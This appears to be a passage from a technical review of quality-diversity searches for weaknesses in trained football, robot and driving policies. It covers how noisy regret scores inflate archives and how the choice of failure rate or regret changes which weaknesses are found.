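The size of the inflation depends on how random the outcomes are. The table shows the average stored score after 100 scenarios, with four episodes per pairing as before. In every row the target and the reference are equally good, so the true regret is zero.

| What happens in an episode | Standard error of one score | Average stored score after 100 scenarios |
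|---|---|---|
| The result is always the same | 0 | 0 |
| The team in the first seat scores 5% of the time (or 95%) | 0.15 | 0.43 |
| It scores 20% of the time (or 80%) | 0.28 | 0.69 |
| It scores 50% of the time | 0.35 | 0.82 |
| Either team scores, with equal chances | 0.71 | 1.65 |

The last row has the most noise because each episode is worth either 1 or −1.

These differences can push real weaknesses out of the archive. Suppose a cell holds a position from which the reference always scores and the target never does, so the true regret is 1 and every measurement gives exactly 1. A scenario from the last row of the table has no true regret, but its measured regret is 1.5 or more with probability 9/256. After 100 such scenarios have been tried in the cell, the chance that one of them has replaced the real weakness is at least 97%. Measuring the real weakness again cannot restore it, because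 its measured regret is never more than 1.

MAP-Elites creates new scenarios by mutating stored ones, so a position stored because of a lucky score leads to more positions like it. In CMA-ME, the version that MADRID used on football, a lucky score also counts as an improvement to the archive, so luck affects both what the search keeps and where it looks next.

### How far luck could explain the football scores

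Samvelyan and colleagues include no step that scores a stored scenario again, either in their algorithm or in the appendix that lists its settings. The appendix gives three runs for each reference policy, 5,000 iterations, and four *emitters*, the parts of CMA-ME that propose new scenarios, but not how many scenarios each emitter proposes per iteration. If each run filled one reference's grid of 160 cells and each emitter proposed only one scenario per iteration, the average cell received 125 scenarios. The real number was probably higher, because CMA-ME needs to compare several proposals to learn which directions are promising. The scenarios were not spread evenly over the cells, but the case of 100 challengers is realistic for this archive.

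Repeated noisy scoring could produce the finding that a nominally weaker reference did better than TiZero on about 90% of the stored scenarios, even if none of them had any true regret. In the example where both policies score half of the time, the highest of ten regret measurements is above zero 99% of the time. If both score in only one episode in 20, it is still above zero 81% of the time.

The references' scoring rate of about 70% has the same problem if it comes from the episodes used to select the scenarios, and the paper does not describe a separate set of episodes. When measured regret is 0.75 or more in a scenario whose true regret is zero, the reference scores in 89% of its episodes.

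Luck could also partly explain why regret was highest when the ball was near the goal that the reference was attacking. Noise is probably largest there, since attacks from the far end usually run out of time whichever policy is playing.

Later saved copies of TiZero also exposed more regret than earlier ones. Luck can raise the stored scores of a late copy even where that copy plays just like TiZero, but it has less effect on an early copy that seldom scores. If the reference copy scores 20% of the time from a position where TiZero scores 50%, the best of 100 measurements has a 19% chance of reaching 0.75, compared with 97% when both score 50% of the time.

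The scenario with a score of 1.75 could also be a lucky result. Suppose that from its position either policy would score half of the time and concede a tenth of the time. The chance of measuring 1.75 or more in eight episodes is then about 1 in 8,000, which would be strong evidence if the researchers had chosen the position in advance. But a grid of 160 cells with 100 scenarios each involves 16,000 measurements, and about two of them would reach 1.75 by luck if every position were like this one. Most positions are probably less eventful, so the number would be smaller, but the score still needs confirming in new episodes.

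A policy that shoots into its own net or passes to a player who is clearly offside has made a mistake, whatever the measured regret. Failures that involve shooting at the opponent's goal are less certain. If TiZero's shot was saved and the reference's went in, the reference may have made a better choice or may only have been luckier.

The comparison with the simpler searches also holds in part. The search that stored the best random scenarios used the same replacement rule, so luck inflated its archive too, and MADRID's lead over it must have another source. Mutation could have found worse weaknesses or positions with more random outcomes, and the scores alone are not enough to tell which. The search that kept no archive had no such inflation, so luck explains some of the other two searches' lead over it.

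Running the search with TiZero as its own reference would measure the inflation directly, because every true score would be zero. This would take one more search per random seed.

### More episodes for every scenario

The simplest remedy is to run more episodes before comparing scores. However, repeating a measurement $N$ times divides its standard deviation only by $\sqrt{N}$, as Flageat and Cully (2020) note in *Fast and stable MAP-Elites in noisy domains using deep grids*. In the example where both policies score half of the time, the average stored score after 100 scenarios falls from 0.82 with four episodes per pairing to 0.44 with 16 and about 0.22 with 64. If simulation accounts for most of the running time, using 16 or 64 episodes would extend the football run from 8.5 days to about 34 or 136 days.

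Justesen and colleagues compared searches that evaluated every solution 1, 10 or 100 times. One test was the Rastrigin function, a standard mathematical problem with many local peaks, with random noise added. When both the scores and the features that determine a solution's cell were noisy, the archive got worse as the search continued, because unstable solutions gradually filled it. They measured the archive's quality with the true values, which researchers don't have on real problems. Evaluating every solution 100 times seemed to work best on the Rastrigin function, but 10 times worked best in a simulation of a two-legged walking robot.

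Repeated scoring also leaves fewer evaluations for new solutions. Flageat and colleagues gave each method 1,024 evaluations per round, so a search that evaluated every solution 32 times could try only 32 new ones. It did well when the features were noisy but explored poorly on harder control problems, such as controlling a simulated four-legged robot called Ant.

### Scoring stored scenarios again during the search

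Most new scenarios are clearly worse than the one stored in their cell, and a few episodes are enough to reject them. The *adaptive sampling* method of Justesen and colleagues concentrates evaluations on the close cases. It evaluates a new solution repeatedly and discards it once its average falls below that of the stored solution. The new solution replaces the stored one only if its average is higher after as many evaluations as the stored one has had. Whenever the method discards a new solution, it also evaluates the stored one once more.

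In football, one evaluation would be one episode of each pairing. Suppose a scenario with no regret holds a cell because its estimated regret, by luck, averaged 1 over its first four evaluations. If it is evaluated once more for each challenger and survives 16 of them, its average over all 20 evaluations should fall to about 4/20 = 0.2. A genuine weakness would keep its high average.

Adaptive sampling has shown mixed benefits. On the Rastrigin function with noisy scores and exact features, it produced better archives than any fixed number of evaluations. In the walking simulation, which Justesen and colleagues ran only once, it came second to evaluating every solution 10 times. When a stored solution turns out to belong in another cell, their method moves it and promotes the next best from a list of ten that it keeps for each cell. Flageat and Cully tested the method without this step, and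 with noisy features it did worse than plain MAP-Elites. MADRID would not need the step because the ball's starting position, which determines the cell, is known exactly.

Adaptive sampling is hard to run in parallel because the number of evaluations one solution needs depends on the results of others. Flageat and colleagues also found that it did well on a simple robot arm, but that in harder tasks it used so much of the evaluation budget on stored solutions that it explored poorly.

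Extract-ME reserves a quarter of each round's evaluations for solutions already in the archive. If a round has 128 evaluations, 96 go to new solutions and 32 to stored ones. The algorithm takes these stored solutions out of the archive, evaluates them again, adds the results to all of their earlier ones, and lets them compete with the new solutions for a place. Each cell holds up to eight solutions, so another can move up when the best one is taken out. The best solution in a cell is the most likely to be evaluated again, so re-evaluation focuses on the scores that luck is most likely to have raised.

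In tests on simulated robots, with ten runs per task, Extract-ME did at least as well as the best of five other methods on every task and beat all of them on Ant. Another method, Archive-Sampling, evaluates the entire archive again in every round. It was among the best methods where it could run, but it could not run on the two tasks with 1,024 cells, because storing two solutions per cell would have required 2,048 evaluations per round and the limit was 1,024. Flageat and colleagues also added their changes to an existing method, PGA-MAP-Elites, and got better archives with the same total number of evaluations on all three tasks they tried.

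In the football search, the same rule would set aside 5,000 of at least 20,000 evaluations per run to re-evaluate archived scenarios, or about 31 for each of the 160 cells. If each of these added four episodes of each pairing, a scenario that stayed in its cell throughout would gain about 125 episodes per pairing. In the example where both policies score half of the time, this would reduce the standard error from 0.35 to about 0.06. However, the search would try a quarter fewer new scenarios, and a scenario that entered the archive late would have a less reliable score.

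These experiments show that re-scoring improves archives of robot controllers. None of them used regret, where the score is a difference between two noisy averages. The arithmetic suggests re-scoring should help with regret too, but the size of the benefit is unknown.

### Keeping several scenarios in each cell

Flageat and Cully avoid repeated evaluations. Their *deep grid* stores up to 50 solutions in each cell. A new solution always enters its cell, and if the cell is full, it replaces one of the 50 at random, whatever their scores. To create new solutions, the algorithm picks a random cell, then picks a solution from it with probability proportional to its score. A solution that scored well by luck may therefore have a few offspring, but they will usually score lower, and random replacement soon removes the original. A solution that is actually good has many offspring that also score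 well, so its relatives come to fill the cell. Their scores serve as repeated measurements of nearly the same solution.

Experiments on the Rastrigin function, a robot arm and a six-legged robot compared deep grids with other methods, with noise added to both the scores and the features. Plain MAP-Elites placed fewer than 20% of its solutions in the correct cell, while deep grids got about 80% of cells right. Deep grids also had the highest total quality, but by a smaller margin, because averaging over a mixed group lowers each cell's quality.

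The larger of these two gains would not carry over to the football archive, where the cells have no noise. The method also assumes that solutions in the same cell perform similarly. A football cell fixes only the ball's approximate position, not the positions of the 20 outfield players. Fifty scenarios in one cell could include an open goal and a crowded penalty area, and their average would describe neither. Cells that also accounted for the players' positions would make the assumption more plausible but require many more episodes to fill.

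### Scoring the final archive on new episodes

Even if the search does nothing about noise, a researcher can rescore the finished archive and report only the new results, as Rutherford and colleagues do with their worst-case test in *No Regrets*. Quality-diversity researchers routinely rescore archives when they compare methods. Flageat and colleagues call the archive a search returns *illusory* and build a *corrected* one by evaluating each solution 512 more times, taking the median and moving the solution to the cell where it belongs. Justesen and colleagues evaluate each solution 100 more times on the walking task.

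Running 200 new episodes of each pairing would cut the standard error in the half-and-half example to 0.05. For all 160 scenarios in one football grid, this would take 64,000 episodes, at most 40% of the 160,000 or more that the search used.

Red-teaming is the practice of attacking a system to find its faults. *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* bases its failure rates on four attempts per environment. The method keeps only environments in which the robot failed at least once and succeeded at least once, so the recorded success rate in any set of them is at most 75%. The researchers set aside a fifth of the environments for testing and gave the robot four new attempts in each. In environments drawn at random near the default settings, a robot controlled by the model π0.5 succeeded in 77% of the new attempts, which is above the maximum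 possible for the original attempts.

The excess over 75% is small enough to be chance. But the recorded average could have been 75% only if the robot had failed exactly once in every environment, so the success rate probably exceeded the recorded average by more than that. The two weaker models succeeded 29% and 56% of the time on the same kind of test set. Both rates are within the range that the recorded scores allowed, so they give no evidence either way.

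The same method also limits the effect of a single lucky score during the search. Each cell has a threshold that starts at zero, and the search rewards a new environment for exceeding this threshold rather than for beating the highest score so far. After each new environment, the threshold moves a tenth of the way towards that environment's failure rate, if this is higher. For example, one measurement of 0.75 raises a threshold of 0.5 only to 0.525. The researchers introduced the threshold because four attempts allow only a few different scores, so most comparisons with the highest score would be ties. The threshold slows the effect of luck but does not remove it, since it never falls.

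Scoring the final archive again corrects the scores, but it cannot recover scenarios the search discarded. In the example where a chance-driven position replaced a genuine weakness, new episodes would show that the stored scenario has no regret, and the cell would appear to contain no weakness. Keeping several scenarios per cell during the search and scoring them all at the end reduces this loss, but the computation required grows with the number kept.

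Picking the highest of the new scores also brings back some of the bias. If all 160 scenarios in a grid had zero regret and each new score had a standard error of 0.05, the highest new score would still be about 0.13 on average. A researcher who wants to report the worst weakness should use one set of new episodes to choose the scenario and another to measure it.

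## Which weaknesses each score finds and which it misses

Even with unlimited episodes and noise-free measurements, a search would find different weaknesses depending on the score it used. Failure rate, regret against a reference policy and regret against a best response are highest in different positions, and some weaknesses score zero on all three.

### Four positions and three scores

In each of four hypothetical positions in simulated football, a team attacks the target policy's defence, and only the attackers have time to score. A goal is worth 1.

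In the blocked-goal position, no policy can score. In the missed-pass position, a teammate stands free in front of the net. The reference usually passes to that player, while the target usually shoots. In the unused-gap position, a run from midfield would get behind the target's defenders, but neither the target nor the reference makes that run. In the weak-marking position, the target's defenders leave a striker unmarked and every policy scores.

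| Position | Target scores | Reference scores | Best response scores | Failure rate | Regret against reference | Regret against best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked goal | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Missed pass | 20% | 70% | 80% | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Unused gap | 30% | 30% | 90% | 0.7 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Weak marking | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Failure rate, the share of episodes in which the target does not score, ranks the blocked goal first, although the target cannot do better there. Regret against the reference finds only the missed pass. If the reference had scored 10% of the time from the unused gap, regret there would be −0.2, and the search would treat the target as playing well in that position. Regret against a best response finds both the missed pass and the unused gap. None of the scores finds the weak marking.

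The difference between the last two columns is the amount by which the reference falls short of a best response:

$$V^\theta(\pi_R, \pi_T) - V^\theta(\pi_T, \pi_T) = \text{Regret}^\theta(\pi_T) - \big[V^\theta(b, \pi_T) - V^\theta(\pi_R, \pi_T)\big]$$

The bracketed term is 0.1 for the missed pass and 0.6 for the unused gap. If it were the same everywhere, the reference would still rank positions correctly. Because it varies, the search favours positions where the reference plays nearly as well as possible, which may not be the positions where the target plays worst.

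### Swapping the sides

The score misses the weak marking because it compares two attackers facing the same defence, so a weakness that both exploit cancels out in the subtraction. The weakness shows up if the score instead compares defenders against the target's fixed attack. The target concedes every time and earns −1. A reference that marks the striker and concedes 40% of the time earns −0.4, so the regret is −0.4 − (−1) = 0.6. If the best possible defence concedes 20% of the time, regret against a best response is 0.8. But a reference that also leaves the striker unmarked earns −1, and the score is again zero.

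Failure rate also changes when the target defends. It is 1 for the weak marking, but it is also 1 when an attacker stands in front of an empty net and no defender could arrive in time.

The football search by Samvelyan and colleagues can reach such mirrored positions without a separate run, because it covers the whole pitch and the reference's team is often defending. It still needs a reference that defends against TiZero's attack better than TiZero itself does.

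When the reference attacks, regret reveals only the holes in the target's defence that the target's own attack fails to use. The search could detect TiZero's trouble with slow opponents because TiZero's own attackers always sprint, so self-play never exposed the fault. If they had also walked past TiZero's defenders, the two terms of the regret would have been equal and the score zero.

A position's NashConv, the sum of the two sides' best-response regrets, is zero for the blocked goal and positive for the other three.

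### Mistakes the references share with the target

The unused gap scores zero because the reference makes the same mistake as the target. This is a particular risk when the references are earlier versions of the target, as 48 of the 51 were in the football search. Any mistake that TiZero learned early in training and never unlearned is probably present in most of its saved copies, so adding more copies would not help.

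TiZero's passing shows why it helps to include references other than saved copies of TiZero. Samvelyan and colleagues contrast its reluctance to pass to better-placed teammates with the three built-in bots, which make such passes consistently, and say the approach seems unfamiliar to TiZero. If the saved copies are equally reluctant, only the 3 bot grids out of 51, or 6%, could record this weakness, and a search that used the copies alone might have missed it.

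REGUARD, a method from *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers* (2026), searches for changing network conditions in which a trained controller does badly. It measures regret in each candidate scenario against the strongest policy from a reference class, whereas the football search uses only one reference for each new scenario. Adding a policy to REGUARD's class can therefore raise a scenario's true score but never lower it. The scores still depend on the class, because regret is zero if every policy in it makes the same mistake as the controller.

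Choosing the reference separately for each scenario can also introduce irreducible regret, as in the T-mazes. If a controller's readings don't indicate whether a network's capacity is about to double or halve, any controller will have regret in at least one of the two scenarios.

### Payoffs, short episodes and unreachable positions

The football search uses 128-step episodes and counts only goals, so it favours weaknesses that lose goals immediately. Suppose a careless midfield pass loses the target 0.05 goals in the long run but only 0.01 within 128 steps, and the target makes ten such passes per match. Suppose it also makes one poor shooting decision per match, which loses it 0.4 goals immediately. The passes lose more goals per match than the shot (0.5 against 0.4), but the search scores the shot 40 times as high as a pass.

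A passing error also counts only if it affects whether a goal is scored before the scenario ends. If TiZero passes to an offside teammate in midfield, where neither policy would have scored in time, the free kick it gives away is not counted. Playing every scenario for the length of a full match would remove this bias but take about 23 times as many steps. It would also add randomness, because many later events would affect the result.

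Randomly generating the starting positions biases the score in another way, because the score does not favour positions that occur in real matches. If an opponent can bring about a position with probability $q$ per match, exploiting it adds at most about $q$ times the regret in that position to the opponent's result. A regret of 1.75 in a position that arises once in 1,000 matches therefore adds less than 0.002 goals per match, while a regret of 0.05 in a position that arises in every match can add nearly 30 times as much.

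How often a position occurs in ordinary matches is only a rough guide to $q$. Training an opponent to reach the position from kick-off would give a better estimate.

### One weakness in many cells

In the football archive, a scenario's cell depends only on where the ball starts and which reference was used to score it. Samvelyan and colleagues observe that regret tends to be uniform across similar positions on the pitch, as one widespread weakness would produce. If the cells are roughly square, a typical mutation moves the ball by about one cell's width and leaves the players in a similar arrangement. A single flaw can therefore appear in many neighbouring cells and in the grids of many references.

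A reference did better than TiZero in 90% of the stored scenarios, but this figure is a share of archive entries, not a count of weaknesses.

The grid can also hide weaknesses. TiZero might pass to an offside teammate, shoot from a narrow angle or fail to stop a slow attacker, all with the ball in the same part of the pitch. Each reference's grid keeps only the highest-scoring scenario there. Some of the other weaknesses may appear in another reference's grid, but the method doesn't ensure this.

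*SPHINX* (Do, Cao and colleagues, 2026) points out that driving scenarios with equal loss can expose different weaknesses. A search based on loss may not distinguish a collision caused by detecting another vehicle too late from one caused by accelerating too confidently. The method therefore examines how the policy made its decisions as well as the outcome. For each video frame, it estimates which parts of the image influenced the policy, how uncertain the controls were and how abruptly they changed. One language model diagnoses the problem from this evidence, and another plans new scenarios that should trigger it again.

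To check these explanations, Do and colleagues hid the image regions that the method had marked as important, and the car's steering changed clearly. Hiding the same number of random regions had almost no effect. The test covered only 13 frames of one steering sequence. It shows that the regions mattered for steering, but not that the written diagnosis was right.

### Failure rate in tests of robots

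*Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (October 2026) uses failure rate as its score. Its method, Q-DEG, changes colours and the positions of objects, the camera and the lights in a simulated room where a robot has to pick up and place objects.

The failure rate alone cannot separate impossible environments from those the robot could learn to handle. In a random search that drew environments uniformly from the whole valid range, the robots failed every attempt in most environments. Out of about 800 environments per model, the robot both succeeded and failed at least once in an average of 0 for π0-FAST, 29 for OpenVLA-OFT and 179 for π0.5. A search for the highest failure rate would have had hundreds of environments tied at 100%.

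Q-DEG gives a score of zero to any environment where all four attempts fail, much as Mead and colleagues do for scenarios that a student has never solved. It also repairs scenes that contradict the instruction. For example, if the task is to pick up the bowl next to the plate and the search has placed the bowl far away, a solver moves the objects just enough to put them close together again.

The zero rule changes which environments rank highest. If the robot fails a fraction $f$ of the time, the average score from four attempts is $f - f^4$, which is highest at $f = 0.63$ and zero at $f = 1$. In the football example, the rule gives 0.46 for the unused gap, 0.39 for the missed pass and 0 for the blocked goal. It removes the impossible position without a reference, but a position where the target always fails and another policy always succeeds would also score 0.

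This rule is reasonable for Q-DEG because, after the search, the researchers retrain the robot on its own successful attempts in the difficult environments, and an environment with no success provides nothing to imitate. Someone who only wanted to find the robot's worst failures would miss many of them under this rule.

Unlike the football archive, its archive assigns each environment to a cell based on the robot model's internal state. The researchers record the activations just before the model's action output at the start of each attempt and compress them to two numbers, which place the environment in a 100 × 100 grid. Two rooms that look different to a person but produce similar activations fall into the same cell. This may separate weaknesses better than a hand-picked feature, although the two numbers retain only about half of the variation in the activations.

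Q-DEG produced more diverse environments than a search that maximised failure rate alone, whose environments clustered around a few arrangements. The researchers measured diversity by comparing the environments' opening images. Environments that look different do not necessarily make the robot fail for different reasons, since one grasping error could occur under many lighting conditions.

### Scenario loss and realism in driving

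Driving studies usually search for scenarios with a high loss, such as a collision or a poor reward. Without further limits, this search finds loopholes. Nie, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation Through Test-Time Preference Alignment*, describe earlier methods in which another vehicle spins in place or makes a physically impossible turn to hit the car under test. Their own method, SAGE, adjusts recorded traffic and always ranks a path that keeps the other vehicle on the road above one that leaves it, however effective the second is at causing a crash. Among paths that stay on the road, SAGE weighs the chance of causing a collision against realism.

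The researchers tested several methods against a car that replays a recorded drive and against one with a learned driving policy. The penalties in the table come from the recorded-drive tests, and lower is better.

| Method | Collisions, recorded drive | Collisions, learned policy | Penalty for unrealistic behaviour | Penalty for crossing lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based attacker | 100% | 66% | 2.8 | 7.7 |
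| CAT, an earlier method | 95% | 30% | 8.9 | 9.1 |
| SAGE, most aggressive | 76% | 28% | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| SAGE, balanced | 50% | 14% | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| SAGE, most realistic | 16% | 11% | 0.3 | 0.9 |

SAGE causes fewer collisions than the rule-based attacker at every setting, but its scenarios are much more plausible. Collision rates alone cannot show which method finds more real weaknesses. A car that replays a recorded drive cannot react to an attacker, so a 100% collision rate against it does not show that a better driver would have crashed too.

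A realistic scenario can be impossible to survive. For example, a child may step out one metre in front of a car, too close for any driver to stop. A loss with a realism penalty could therefore still rank an unavoidable crash first, just as failure rate ranks the blocked goal first.

Do and colleagues try to exclude unavoidable crashes directly. They accept a scenario only if the simulator can run it, the movements are physically possible and the other vehicles obey traffic rules, so that the policy under test is responsible for any crash. The traffic-rule condition is only a rough substitute for checking that a crash was avoidable. Taken literally, it excludes every driver on the wrong side of the road, yet the researchers' own tests include wrong-way drivers. After retraining with their scenarios, the four driving models completed 81% to 93% of those tests without an infraction, up from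 24% to 40%.

### Regret against an ideal path

In some tasks, the best possible result can be computed, so regret needs no reference policy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues did this for their mazes. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026) reports something similar for a simulated robot that must visit numbered tiles in order while avoiding obstacles. One language model writes the room layouts and another criticises them. If a layout causes enough failures or crashes, or if the robot reaches too few tiles, the system creates similar layouts. Otherwise it asks for something new.

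Hodge and colleagues define "regret" as the robot's average path length divided by the length of the shortest path. They do not use it to guide the search, and their results suggest that it would have been a poor guide. The language model's layouts led to fewer successes and more collisions than random ones, but the regret values were similar. They explain that their regret measures how efficient the route was and does not account for how hard the scenario was to complete.

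Regret may also miss weaknesses because of how failures are recorded. When a robot visits a wrong tile, the episode ends and its path length counts as zero. Suppose the shortest path is 1,000 steps and a robot always succeeds in 1,200, so its ratio is 1.2. If another robot takes 1,200 steps in half of its episodes and visits a wrong tile in the other half, its average is 600 and its ratio is 0.6, which looks better than taking the shortest path every time. If the regret calculation uses these averages, some of the failures that the search is trying to find will lower the regret.

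An exact best value must also be achievable with the information the robot has. The shortest path assumes knowledge of the whole room, but the robot detects obstacles with seven sensor beams and cannot see behind them. Some of its extra distance may therefore be unavoidable exploration. Dividing by the length of the shortest path avoids weak references but can overstate how much better any robot with those sensors could do.

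### The case for each score

Failure rate needs only the target. With the same number of episodes per pairing, it takes half as many episodes in total as regret, because there is no reference to run. It also suits a hospital deciding where it can safely use a robot, which needs to know every room in which the robot fails, including rooms in which every robot would fail. Regret would leave those rooms out. For finding mistakes that training could fix, however, failure rate can easily be misleading. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues made their training search minimise the student's return instead of maximising its regret, unsolvable mazes took up about half or more of the stored scenarios.

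Regret against a reference comes with an example of better play. For the missed pass, a researcher can watch how the reference scores from the same position. An opponent with no special preparation can also exploit this weakness, so a developer who expects ordinary opponents might sensibly fix the missed pass before the unused gap, although regret against a best response is 0.6 for both. However, low regret against the references is almost uninformative when they may share the target's mistakes.

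Regret against a best response covers the most weaknesses, and it suits settings where opponents will study the target and prepare against it. The main obstacle is the computation it requires. Scoring a football scenario with one reference takes at most 1,024 steps. Training a responder for one million steps on each scenario, the budget that *Beyond Reasoning* used for each responder in Liar's Poker, would take almost 1,000 times as many. One responder could instead learn to play from many starting positions, but it might play some of them badly.

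The scores that take less compute can help decide where to search for a best response. The blocked goal and the unused gap both have a high failure rate and no regret against the reference. A best response would add information in both positions, because it would score from the gap but not from the blocked goal. Positions where the target scores easily are worth testing from the defending side.

### Checks a reader can apply

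Readers can test how much an archive depends on its references by scoring the stored scenarios against a different set of references. In the football case, they would run all 51 references on each of the 160 scenarios. With four episodes per pairing, that takes 33,280 episodes, including self-play, which is about a fifth of the minimum that one search used. Comparing the best saved copy with the best bot on each scenario would show which weaknesses depend on one kind of reference. The chosen references should then be scored on new episodes.

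Samvelyan and colleagues did part of this check by reporting regret separately for each reference, but their results do not show whether a scenario found using one reference would also have high regret when measured against the others.

A stronger test is to train a best response from the archived positions and compare its winnings with the reference's. The archive understates the target's regret by at least the difference. The same responder should also train on positions that the search discarded or scored near zero, because weaknesses like the unused gap would be there. The main football results do not include this test. Researchers have trained responders against fixed policies in poker and Go, but from the normal start of the game.

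Retraining the target on the scenarios that a search found is a partial substitute. If the retrained version succeeds more often, it can serve as a reference, and the original had room to improve. In Q-DEG's held-out test environments, retraining raised the success rate of π0.5 from 38% to 82% and that of OpenVLA-OFT from 47% to 69%. The original policies' average regret in success rate was therefore at least 44 and 22 percentage points, respectively. The success rate of π0-FAST rose only from 55% to 56%, which leaves it unclear whether its remaining failures were unavoidable or retraining failed to correct them.

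Do and colleagues' results allow the same calculation for driving. Their most recent model, RAP-ResNet, completed 31% of the difficult test scenarios before retraining and 92% afterwards, so its average regret before retraining was at least 61 percentage points. It could be higher, because retraining on a policy's own successes cannot teach a move that the policy never tries. Neither study reports these differences as regret.

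The remaining check is to plant a weakness and see whether the search finds it. A researcher could take a trained football policy, force its defenders to ignore attackers on the left wing, and then run the search without using that knowledge. Nobody knows all the weaknesses of the trained policies used in the football, robot and driving experiments, so the share that the search found can't be calculated.

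The closest equivalents are the simple poker players with known flaws, such as always calling, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues' Keys and Chests environment, where a known, rare type of scenario exposes a wrong goal.

Planting the flaw in different policies would test each score separately. If only the target ignores the left wing, a reference that attacks there should expose the flaw, provided the target does not attack there itself. If the references share the flaw, their defence cannot expose it when the sides are swapped. If a policy attacks only on the right, the flaw would affect neither term of the score, and only a new opponent that attacks on the left would find it.
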